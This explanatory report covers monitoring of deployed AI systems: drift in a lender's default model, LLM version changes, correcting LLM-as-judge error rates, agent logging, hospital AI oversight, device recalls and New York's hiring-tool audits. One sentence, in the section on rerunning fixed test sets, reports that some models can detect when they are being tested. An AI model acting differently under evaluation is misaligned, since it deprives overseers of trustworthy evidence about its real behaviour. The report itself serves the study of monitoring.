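Even when the inputs do change, they can fit very different default rates. Suppose the self-employed share rises from 20% to 21.25%. If each group's risk is the same as before, the default rate is now 4.1%. But perhaps defaults have become more common, while defaulters and reliable borrowers each look as they did at validation, when half of the defaulters and 18.75% of the others were self-employed. The default rate must then be 8%, because

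0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × 18.75% = 21.25%

The applications alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without restrictions on the model, its accuracy on new data can be determined only if the old labelled data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the change together leave just one possible P(Y|X). Therefore, no single method works for every kind of change.

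Solozobov illustrates the limit of label-free measures with 1.37 million LendingClub loans from 2008 to 2018. Reversing the recorded outcomes of up to 25% of a year's loans changed none of four such measures. They could not have changed, because they are calculated without outcomes, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic but is not separate evidence of the limit.

The same study's results on unaltered data matter more in practice. Solozobov trained a model on loans from 2008 and combined the four measures into one alert score. The alert reached its highest severity in 2011 and stayed there through 2018 because the applicants had changed so much. When Solozobov deliberately damaged the input data, the combined score differed from the score on undamaged data in only one year. The separate measures showed the damage more often, but only by comparison with an undamaged copy of the same data,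 which a working lender doesn't have.

Solozobov suggests that disagreement between models could reveal a change in P(Y|X) when the inputs look stable. This can't work with two locked models, because their disagreement depends only on the inputs. A second model trained on more recent loans might disagree with the first, but then the new information comes from the recent labels.

The lender can learn more by collecting data that the model doesn't use. Leest and colleagues recommend combining a model's statistics with outside information, such as market conditions. If higher rents have made borrowers riskier, published rent figures may show the cause even while the application data look normal. But the lender would have no evidence of how much the default rate had risen until borrowers missed payments, about three months after it granted the loans.

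## How are generative AI systems and agents monitored?

The lender eventually learns whether each borrower defaulted. Suppose it also answers borrowers' questions with a *large language model*, a system trained on huge amounts of text to generate new text. Two good answers to the same question may share hardly any words, and often no later event shows whether an answer was right. If the model can also look up accounts and change payment dates, it is part of an *agent*, a system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal. An agent can take a wrong step and still produce a correct final message.

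The same question can also produce different answers. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each at random according to a set of probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025) explain that even these probabilities vary between identical requests, depending on the hardware and on which other requests the vendor's computers are processing at the same time. If an assistant answers a question wrongly 10% of the time, an auditor who asks it once has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and an auditor who asks it ten times still has about a one-in-three chance.

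### When the vendor changes the model

Many firms rent a language model from a vendor, who can update it. The best-known evidence of what an update can do comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 no longer worked through the problem step by step as instructed, and it labeled nearly every number composite. It was right about half the time because half the numbers were composite. Because the two versions were dated separately, a customer could have avoided the drop by staying on the March version.

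Chauvin and colleagues later looked for changes that vendors don't announce with a new version name. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which ten providers offered their models, and compared the probabilities of the first token in the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The providers they contacted confirmed none of the changes, though one, Nebius, replied that it makes changes regularly. The test costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, but most endpoints don't return these probabilities, and the test can't show whether the answers became worse.

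A firm can reduce the risk by choosing a fixed version of a model instead of a general name that always points to the latest one. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine vendors. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently referred to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one described in the vendor's safety evaluation. Even when a firm uses a fixed version, the vendor may change the safety filters or hidden instructions around the model. The study covered only public documentation, so a bank or hospital may be able to get more information by contract.

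The firm's own updates can also change how a system behaves. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that new instructions or reference documents can do this without any visible change to the code. If the lender's assistant looks up charges in a fee schedule, an error in a new version of the schedule will appear in its answers.

### Rerunning a fixed test set

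The most direct way to check for such changes is to ask the system the same questions again. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford Medicine does this for ChatEHR, a system that applies language models to patients' records. For each fixed task, such as screening patients for transfer, the team compiles a set of records with answers that clinicians have agreed on. It reruns the set whenever a vendor updates or withdraws a model. It also periodically re-extracts the data for some of these patients and compares the new data with the original, which can reveal a broken data feed even if the model hasn't changed.

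*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for comparing version t of a system with version t+1:

D = P[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g is the type of outcome a version produces for request x, such as answering, declining or passing the request to staff. If the lender reruns 500 old requests and 40 get a different type of outcome, D is 8%. Someone should read those 40, because some may be improvements. D doesn't change if the assistant still answers but now quotes the wrong fee, so the lender must also score the answers for correctness.

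Randomness alone can produce a positive D. If an unchanged assistant passes a certain question to staff 10% of the time, two runs will disagree on it 18% of the time. The lender should therefore run the old version twice and use the disagreement between those runs as the baseline.

A fixed test set covers only the requests that someone foresaw. Shah and colleagues concluded that no set of benchmarks could anticipate everything staff might ask in ChatEHR's chat window. Rao and colleagues noted that some models can detect when they are being tested, so a good score is weaker evidence of how the system behaves in actual use.

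### What reviewers and users find

A firm can monitor a generative AI system in use by having experts read a sample of its real outputs. Stanford University (2026) reports physicians' feedback on 100 hospital discharge summaries drafted with AI. The physicians found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations (invented statements) in 2%. Experts can disagree about how serious an error is. One summary omitted that the patient had already completed a nine-day course of antibiotics. A physician thought this likely to cause moderate harm, but independent reviewers saw no risk.

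Small random samples often miss rare errors. If one output in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, a random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including such an error. Reviewers can improve their chances by also reading the riskiest outputs, such as notes that change a patient's medication, but they should leave these extra cases out of the overall error rate. They might find a single wrong word that is dangerous but would barely change an average quality score. Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, gives the example of an AI scribe that wrote "Continue tacrolimus" after a doctor and patient had decided to stop the drug because of serious side effects.

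Users see far more outputs than reviewers do. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) used software to group clinicians' written comments on AI-drafted notes by topic. One group of comments concerned sleep medicine, where notes left out symptoms of sleep disorders and clinics' phone numbers. A general test set could easily miss a problem confined to one specialty.

However, users may stop reporting errors. Griot et al. found in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* that clinicians gave less feedback on a hospital assistant in routine use than during the pilot. Corrections to drafts are as ambiguous as loan officers' overrides, because fewer edits may mean that the notes are better or that clinicians are reading them less carefully.

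### Correcting for an imperfect grader

By July 2026, ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions, according to the Shah Lab at Stanford. People can't read that many conversations, so firms increasingly check outputs automatically, often by using a second language model to grade them.

Shah and colleagues estimated 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary in a 10% sample of ChatEHR sessions from September to December 2025. They counted a statement as a hallucination if the patient's record didn't support it, and as an inaccuracy if the record contradicted it. Their method splits a summary into individual facts and checks each one against the record. It can't find omissions, the most frequent problem in the discharge summaries, because it checks only what the summary contains.

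A grader also makes mistakes on the statements it does check. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real errors that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of good outputs that it clears. If e is the true error rate, the share of outputs it flags is

flagged = sensitivity × e + (1 − specificity) × (1 − e)

Solving for e gives a correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for language-model graders:

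e = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the lender's assistant gives 10,000 answers a month and the grader flags 6% of them. If it catches 80% of real errors and clears 97% of good answers, the true error rate is

(0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03/0.77 ≈ 3.9%

| | Answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 390 | 312 |
| Good answers | 9,610 | 288 |
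| Total | 10,000 | 600 |

Almost half the flagged answers are good, and the grader has missed 78 bad ones.

To estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, the lender needs people to label a sample of answers and compare their labels with the grader's. If people have labelled 100 bad answers and 200 good ones, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 6.6% for the true error rate. With 2,000 good answers instead of 200, the interval narrows to 2.7% to 5.1%. Because most answers are good, a small error in the estimated specificity can greatly change the estimated error rate. If the grader clears only 94% of good answers, false alarms alone would account for all of the 6% of answers it flagged.

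These rates are realistic for a current model. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. Its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%, but the specificity was measured on only 94 pairs. The study then applied both figures to 65,704 pairs, assuming the rates stayed constant.

### Did the system change, or the grader?

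An error rate also depends on what the grader is instructed to count. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, producing 565 notes. One model proposed possible errors, and a panel of models tried to refute them. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations.

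The researchers then changed only the reviewing model's instructions, from strict to lenient, and the share of proposed errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes were judged to contain an error. Human checks did not settle which standard was right, because a physician among the researchers upheld 20 of the 21 sampled errors that the panel had accepted but also judged all nine rejected ones to be genuine. A regulator that sets a maximum error rate for scribes therefore also needs to specify the grader and its instructions.

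Changing the grader's version can have a similar effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared an older and a newer version of the model Mistral Small as graders of proposals, using the same instructions. The newer version gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, and switching to it changed 59% of the selected top 30%.

Suppose an update lowers the specificity of the lender's grader from 97% to 94%. The assistant hasn't changed, but the grader now flags 8.9% of its answers instead of 6%. If the lender still uses the old rates in its correction, the estimated error rate rises from 3.9% to 7.6%, and the lender might withdraw a good assistant. If the grader instead became more lenient, the lender could miss a real decline in the assistant's accuracy.

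Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two causes with a fixed set of old outputs that people have already scored:

1. Before monitoring starts, record the average gap between the grader's scores and the human scores on this set.
2. During monitoring, have the current grader rescore one of the old outputs at regular intervals.
3. If the gap changes, attribute the change to the grader, because neither the old outputs nor the human scores can change.
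4. If only the scores on new outputs fall, wait for a set period in case the grader is to blame, then attribute the fall to the system.

Li used 200 old outputs and rescored one of them for every five new outputs. The method detected a switch from one version of Google's Gemini to another as the grader in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on a second. With 50 old outputs, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. The new version was more lenient, so the switch could not have made the system look worse. In a harder test on the first dataset, Li gave the grader stricter instructions, and the method correctly identified the grader as the source of the change in 110 of 120 runs. The method uses anytime-valid tests. When Li instead repeated an ordinary test after every new score, it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had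 changed.

The old outputs can't reveal every problem with a grader. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the same grader can be much better at judging one model's answers than another's. On a set of biology questions, the denominator in the correction (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for another. Using the same sensitivity and specificity for both models made the more accurate one appear worse, with high apparent confidence. People therefore need to label some of the new version's answers when the lender's assistant is updated, even if the grader is the same.

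### Following an agent's steps

In *The do-it-all machine*, Xiao (2026) reports that banks are rushing to understand the risks of multi-purpose bots, which the US banking agencies' April 2026 guidance does not cover. Suppose the lender's agent handles requests to postpone a payment by identifying the borrower, checking the loan's terms, changing the date and sending a confirmation. If a task takes 20 steps and each independently has a 99% chance of success, the agent completes only 82% of tasks without an error.

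Naveed and colleagues warn that the final answer can conceal repeated loops, unnecessary or invalid calls to other software, partly finished tasks and unsafe actions. For the lender, the log should show:

- which borrower's account the agent opened, and whether that borrower had made the request
- which tools it used, with what inputs, and what they returned
- whether the payment date in the loan system matches the one in the confirmation
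- how many steps and retries the task took, and whether a person had to finish it

The third item matters most because it tests whether the agent did what it told the borrower it had done. A rise in retries can also give an early warning. Hyperscribe, a clinical documentation agent described in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), retries a call to a language model up to three times after a temporary connection failure, and up to three times if the reply has the wrong format. A log of final results alone would not show that first attempts had begun to fail more often. Hyperscribe's developers also record each stage and can audit a session if a clinician reports a problem.

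Duke University Health System has published figures on how clinicians use Scout, a tool that searches a patient's record in several steps and cites a source for each claim. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, counted 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over 11 months, with a median response time of 39.9 seconds. The most active fifth of users accounted for 59% of the tasks, so a random sample of tasks would mostly show how those people use Scout. To check whether it works for occasional users, a reviewer would have to sample their tasks separately.

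These figures describe use, and the study did not measure accuracy again. The evidence for accuracy comes from an earlier randomised trial, in which Scout cut the time per task by 37.6% without an unacceptable loss of accuracy. Reviewers checked 187 of Scout's claims and found no invented content, but with a sample of this size the true rate of invented content could be as high as 1.6%. Naveed and colleagues found that evidence on whether monitoring works is especially thin for generative AI, and that much of it comes from vendors.

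### Who may read the logs?

All these checks require people or another model to read conversations that may contain medical or financial details. At Duke, every Scout user acknowledged that the hospital would log their use for safety monitoring, quality improvement and product development. The hospital stores prompts and responses in a log index meant for protected health information. The logs cover the 2,635 users and the patients behind 37,002 records.

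Removing names from logs protects patients but makes some errors impossible to find. Fox and colleagues found that invented patient identities were among the most common failures in scribes' notes, and a reviewer can't spot one if the log leaves out identities. Checking a summary for omissions requires even more private data, because the reviewer has to compare it with the patient's record. An automated grader needs the same access, so a hospital that uses an outside vendor's grader has to either send the vendor patient data or run the grader within its own secure systems.

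Logs can also expose staff. If each prompt carries an employee's name, managers could use the log to judge their work, which might discourage people from asking basic questions or reporting their own mistakes. The lender could show managers only totals and let only a few reviewers outside the employee's line of management read the text.

A firm can also store less. The lender might keep times, error codes and tool calls for every conversation, but the text of only a random 10%. The sample is enough to estimate an error rate, but if a borrower later complains about bad advice, there is a 90% chance that the text is gone. To avoid this, the lender could keep all the text under restricted access and open it only for sampled conversations and complaints, but it would then have far more private data to protect.

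## When does continuous monitoring beat periodic verification?

Checking a system more often helps only if there is new information to check. After a system goes wrong, the firm waits first for data that reveal the problem and then for the next check of those data. If problems are equally likely to start at any time, the second wait averages half the interval between checks:

average detection delay ≈ wait for informative data + ½ × interval between checks

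Continuous monitoring shortens only the second wait.

### The lender's delay

Suppose the lender's default rate jumps from 4% to 5%, and the outcomes of one month's loans are enough to detect the change. Until the lender detects it, every month of lending will produce 100 extra defaults. Continuous monitoring updates the figures as each outcome arrives.

| Informative data | Annual check | Monthly check | Live check |
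|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults, after 12 months | 18 months, 1,800 extra defaults | 12.5 months, 1,250 extra defaults | 12 months, 1,200 extra defaults |
| Missed payments, after 2 months | 8 months, 800 extra defaults | 2.5 months, 250 extra defaults | 2 months, 200 extra defaults |

Suppose that 6% of borrowers normally miss a payment in their first two months and that the share rises to 7.5%. With 10,000 loans, the rise is about six standard errors, so one month's loans are again enough to detect it.

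Whether the lender tracks defaults or missed payments, moving from annual to monthly checks prevents 550 defaults, and moving from monthly to live checks prevents only 50 more. Tracking missed payments instead of defaults prevents 1,000 more defaults on any schedule. The lender would therefore prevent more defaults by checking missed payments once a year than by monitoring defaults live.

Each extra default costs the lender 5,300, so monthly checks save up to 2.9 million per change compared with annual ones, and live checks save up to 265,000 more. If such a change happens once in five years, live checks save at most 53,000 a year more than monthly ones, which might not pay for one analyst. These are upper limits because the lender may not be able to bring defaults back to 4% as soon as it learns of the problem.

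Suppose missed payments reveal only 60% of changes, and the lender discovers the rest from defaults. With monthly checks, the average is then 650 extra defaults (0.6 × 250 + 0.4 × 1,250), still little more than half the 1,200 that occur with a live check of defaults alone.

An annual check can perform worse than its averages. Its delay ranges from 12 to 24 months, so a change at the worst moment leads to 2,400 extra defaults. The averages also depend on the reviewer examining each month's loans separately. If one bad month is pooled with eleven normal ones, the year's default rate is 4.08%, which could easily be chance.

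### When the data arrive at once

Final confirmation of payment fraud may take months, but a card company that texts customers about suspicious payments can get many answers within an hour. Suppose thieves discover a weakness in the company's fraud model and steal 10,000 a day until it notices.

| Check | Average delay | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Annual | 6 months | 1.8 million |
| Monthly | 15 days | 150,000 |
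| Daily | 13 hours | 5,400 |
| Live | 1 hour | 400 |

Here almost the whole loss under an annual, monthly or daily schedule comes from waiting for the next check, so continuous monitoring is clearly better, provided someone responds to the alarms. If nobody reads them until a quarterly meeting, the company in effect has a quarterly check and loses about 460,000 on average.

If the lender's income feed breaks, counting implausible incomes can reveal the fault within minutes, while an annual review would find it after six months on average. The right interval therefore depends on the indicator, and it can make sense to check the same system's data feed continuously and its default rate monthly.

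### The cost of looking more often

Computing an indicator every hour costs little. Most of the expense is paying people to investigate its warnings. Rao and colleagues list hiring staff with AI skills as a problem for every kind of monitoring.

The lender's 20 indicators, tested weekly at the 5% level, produce 52 false alarms a year. If each takes two working days to investigate, the lender spends 104 days on them, nearly half of one analyst's year. Daily tests at the same level would produce 365 false alarms and occupy more than three analysts. Stricter limits would reduce false alarms, but the lender would detect real problems later and lose some of the benefit of continuous monitoring.

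False alarms also cause *alarm fatigue*, in which people who receive too many warnings stop taking them seriously. Suppose the lender receives two real warnings a year in addition to the 52 false alarms. An analyst who dismissed every warning unread would be right 96% of the time but would miss both real problems. If a faster schedule causes alarm fatigue, the lender may discover problems later than it would if it received fewer warnings and someone read them.

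Labels can be the largest cost when experts have to produce them. In the earlier hospital example, radiologists reread 400 scans a month, which takes 400 hours a year at five minutes per scan. Rereading 400 scans once a year takes 33 hours and gives an equally precise error rate, but a change then goes unnoticed for six months on average. Spreading the 400 scans over the year doesn't solve the problem, because each month's 33 scans would contain one or two errors at a 5% error rate and three or four at 10%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The lender doesn't need experts to label outcomes because its loan accounts show who has defaulted.

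Repeating a full examination also takes a lot of staff time. If two auditors need four weeks to interview staff and read files, one examination a year takes 40 working days in total. Monthly examinations would take 480, which is more than two full-time auditors could do, and many of the findings would be the same each time.

### Problems no indicator was built to find

Indicators can detect problems only in what someone chose to measure. Suppose the lender's marketing team starts using the default model to choose which existing customers get a higher credit limit. The validators never tested the model for this purpose, and the indicators stay normal because they cover only new loans. An auditor could discover the new use in an afternoon by asking staff how they use the scores.

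Unlawful inputs can be even harder to see on a dashboard. If a developer adds a field that the law forbids the lender to use, the predictions may become more accurate, which would improve the performance indicators. A reviewer who compares the list of inputs with the law would find the field.

A design flaw can affect the indicators used to monitor a system as well as the system itself. A hospital that monitored Epic's first sepsis model using Epic's own definition of sepsis could have seen reassuring results for years. The Michigan researchers exposed the weakness in a single study by using a different definition.

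Some harms produce no event for a monitoring system to count. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical triage tool that doctors find useless and ignore. The doctors may not report this as a malfunction, so neither the manufacturer nor the regulator learns of the problem. Interviewing a few of them would reveal it. An indicator that tracks a device's accuracy also cannot show whether patients do better with the device than without it. That takes a comparative study, and such studies are rare, judging by the title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026).

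A periodic examination finds these problems only if the examiner looks for them. A yearly review that only recalculates the default rate has the weaknesses of an indicator and is slower. But once an examiner has found a problem, the firm can often check automatically for its return. The lender could compare the model's inputs with an approved list every night and catch the next forbidden field within a day.

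### What incident reports and recalls reveal

Evidence about real systems comes from studies of medical devices, hospitals and hiring tools. These studies show where existing checks fail, but none compared continuous monitoring with periodic verification on the same systems to see what each found, how soon and at what cost.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers and hospitals to report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Babic and colleagues examined 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023, which they linked to a set of 823 AI devices. Every report lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date. In 73% of the reports, nobody had recorded whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general.

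Most of the reports concern a few products. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but this conflicts with their own breakdown, in which the four most-reported product types account for 776 of 943, or 82%. These products aren't necessarily the most dangerous, because the database doesn't record how often people use each device, and a conscientious manufacturer may report more.

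Reading the reports also gave a different picture from counting them. Both reports classified as deaths either stated that the device was not to blame or gave no sign that it was. Another product had only two reports, but in both, an emergency alert had failed to reach the intended staff.

A more basic limitation of relying on complaints is that someone has to notice a single bad event. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that assigns each of 100 patients an 80% chance of a disease that only 30 of them have. No single case proves an error, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. The error becomes obvious only when someone compares predictions with outcomes for the whole group. This is a strong argument for measuring performance systematically, but not necessarily for measuring it in real time. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report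 quarterly on changes to a device's training data or conditions of use.

Recall data suggest that a first annual check at month 12 would come after the riskiest period for an AI medical device. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recall events among 60 of 950 AI devices. Of these, 43.4% occurred within a year of the device's clearance for sale, about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. That share is inflated because recently cleared devices can only have had early recalls, but an estimate that adjusts for follow-up time shows a similar pattern. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, compared with roughly 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

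The same study also supports better testing before release. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjustment for the type of manufacturer, medical specialty and period of clearance. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference before adjustment. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The evidence was weaker after adjustment. Devices with missing information about such studies had an estimated 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with a study, but the plausible range, 0.84 to 3.52, includes no difference.

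Ren and colleagues counted 43 recalls among 903 devices, with a median of 458 days between approval and recall. For 22 of the 43, they found no problem report in the FDA's database and no safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched. The manufacturers may have discovered the faults in those 22 devices through their own tests or monitoring, but the study doesn't show how they were found. Many of the faults may have had little to do with AI, since products that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone.

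### Do hospitals know when their AI is wrong?

Many hospitals don't test models on their own patients. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) cites a survey where 61% of US hospitals with predictive models evaluated accuracy locally and 44% assessed bias. The rates were lower at rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas. A hospital with few technical staff might manage a yearly check with outside help more easily than a continuous monitoring system that it has to run every day.

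The American Hospital Association's 2024 survey added a question about checks after a model's introduction. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (2025), the survey asked what proportion of a hospital's predictive AI had undergone each kind of evaluation on local data. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 79% reported some evaluation or monitoring after introduction, including 58% that did so for most or all of their models. Another 18% didn't know. Because the question combined evaluation with monitoring, a hospital that reviewed its models once could give the same answer as one that tracked them daily.

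ECRI, a US nonprofit that works on patient safety, asked 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, whether they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed to be incorrect or misleading. Thirty-one percent said they had, 34% said they had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported an AI error that had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The survey is small, and these figures are not error rates because ECRI did not count how many outputs the respondents had seen. The 35% who were unsure are still a concern, since most respondents had jobs that involve knowing about such errors.

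ECRI has responded by opening its problem-reporting network to AI errors and near misses (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Its experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. These investigations could reveal dangerous individual failures, but they can't replace measurements across groups of patients, for the reason Babic and colleagues give.

### New York's annual audits

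Since July 2023, New York City law has required periodic verification of certain automated tools used for hiring or promotion. Employers that use these tools must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups or gives them high scores.

Few audits are easy to find. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The others may still have complied with the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools.

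*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 audits, all that the researchers could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one group's selection or scoring rate was less than four-fifths of the comparison group's. The law sets no limit on such gaps, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

The results are also uncertain, because 83% of the audits lacked data on the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8. If the tool also assessed 50 applicants of unknown sex, and all were women, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2, depending on how many of them it selected. When Gerchick and colleagues made this deliberately extreme assumption for each group in turn, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that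 the applicants with missing data had the same mix of sexes and ethnicities as the others.

Other audits contained little information about the employer's own hiring. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so the audit a company publishes may include few or none of its own applicants. Auditors may also use test data when real data are scarce, and some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function.

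Audits often did not follow the annual schedule. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, and some of those appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports. An audit that reuses the previous year's data can't detect later changes.

The city's enforcement did little to correct this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. The city department that enforces the law had examined 32 published bias audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department.

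The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had relied on complaints because its resources were limited, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including one to monitor whether employers meet the annual requirement, but declined to investigate why it received so few complaints.

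Calculating the figures more often would have fixed few of these faults. A live dashboard would still be missing ethnicity data for the same applicants, and pooled data would still not show what one employer's tool does. Automation would help most with missed deadlines. If employers had to file each audit in a central register, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend, a simple program could flag every audit more than a year old.

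## What should follow an alarm, and when does an update need new approval?

A warning prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Suppose the lender's latest default rate is 5%, which is above its warning limit but below its stop limit. The head of credit risk then has ten working days to find the cause.

### Confirming the alarm and limiting the damage

The lender should first check that the data are correct. If a new payment processor caused the loan system to record 100 repaid loans as defaults, the true default rate is still 4% and the model needs no correction.

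If the defaults are real, the lender needs to estimate the harm to decide how fast to act. Each month's extra defaults cost 530,000, and about 1,200 more extra defaults may still come from loans it granted in the past year. The lender can't undo these loans by replacing the model, but it can contact borrowers as soon as they miss a payment.

The lender may have to limit the model's use before it knows the cause of the alarm. Stopping all lending would give up the 350,000 a month that it still earns at a 5% default rate. A breakdown by sales channel may show a better option. If all 100 extra defaults come from the 1,000 loans made through the broker, 14% of those loans default and the lender loses an average of 442 per broker loan. Suspending the broker would then raise monthly profit to 792,000.

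The lender can also fall back on a simpler method, such as fixed limits on income and existing debt. It needs to test this method in advance and check which data the method uses, because a rule based on income will fail along with the model if the income feed is broken.

### Is human review a dependable fallback?

Many firms plan to have people take over when a system fails. If loan officers spent 20 minutes on each of the lender's 10,000 monthly loans, they would need 3,333 hours a month, the full-time work of about 21 people. Applications they refused would take additional time. Reviewing only the broker's 1,000 loans would take about two people.

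Having enough staff doesn't guarantee good decisions. Gaube and colleagues note that human overseers can miss wrong outputs and introduce errors and biases of their own. Badly designed oversight may also create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so. A handover works only if the people taking over understand the current situation. A loan officer who has spent two years confirming a model's decisions may also be out of practice at making them.

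Financial firms and officials have raised similar doubts. In February 2026, industry participants told the Bank of England that existing validation and control methods were under strain as generative AI and agents moved into core processes (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down*). In May, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, questioned using a "human in the loop" to govern AI. They suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

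These doubts seem most justified where staff must approve a constant stream of outputs. They apply less to using people for a short time or for a small group of cases. Making an executive accountable is useful too, but it doesn't give the lender a way to decide tomorrow's applications if the model is switched off.

The lender can test its human fallback much as it tests a model, and the testing also keeps loan officers in practice. Suppose officers review randomly chosen applications without seeing the model's estimates, and grant 200 loans a month. Once the outcomes of a year's 2,400 loans are in, the lender will know the default rate for officer-approved loans to within about 0.8 percentage points.

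### Matching the remedy to the cause

The lender should look for the cause first in the data feed and recent software changes, which are quick to check. It can then compare predicted and actual defaults in each group.

| Remedy | What the firm does | Cause it suits | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Adjusts the predicted probabilities and keeps the ranking | Defaults have become more common in all groups | Only one group has changed, or the ranking is wrong |
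| Retraining | Fits new parameters to recent data | The relation between inputs and outcomes has changed | Recent labels are missing or faulty |
| Rollback | Returns to an earlier version | An update introduced the fault | Borrowers have changed, so the old version is wrong too |
| Withdrawal | Stops using the system | No available version is safe or lawful | The fallback does more harm than the system |

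If the firm can repair a broken data feed quickly, it needs none of these remedies. The broker's loans are a harder case, and recalibrating the model would make it overestimate the risk of everyone else. Retraining on the same inputs would have much the same effect, because those inputs don't distinguish the broker's riskier applicants from the rest. The lender has to add the sales channel as an input or stop accepting the broker's applications.

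The lender could also recalibrate now and retrain later, perhaps after a year. Recalibration requires only one new number, which the lender can estimate from a single month's outcomes, but retraining requires many more defaults from after the change.

For products sold to others, EU law distinguishes withdrawal from recall. The AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), uses *withdrawal* for preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and *recall* for taking it out of service where customers already use it. A manufacturer that only withdraws a faulty scan reader would leave it running in the hospitals that have already bought it.

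### How automatic retraining can make matters worse

Some firms set a system to retrain itself whenever an alarm sounds. Suppose the lender does this, but its software records unfinished loans as repaid, the mistake described earlier. The alarm means the model's 4% estimate is too low, but retraining on those records lowers the estimate further.

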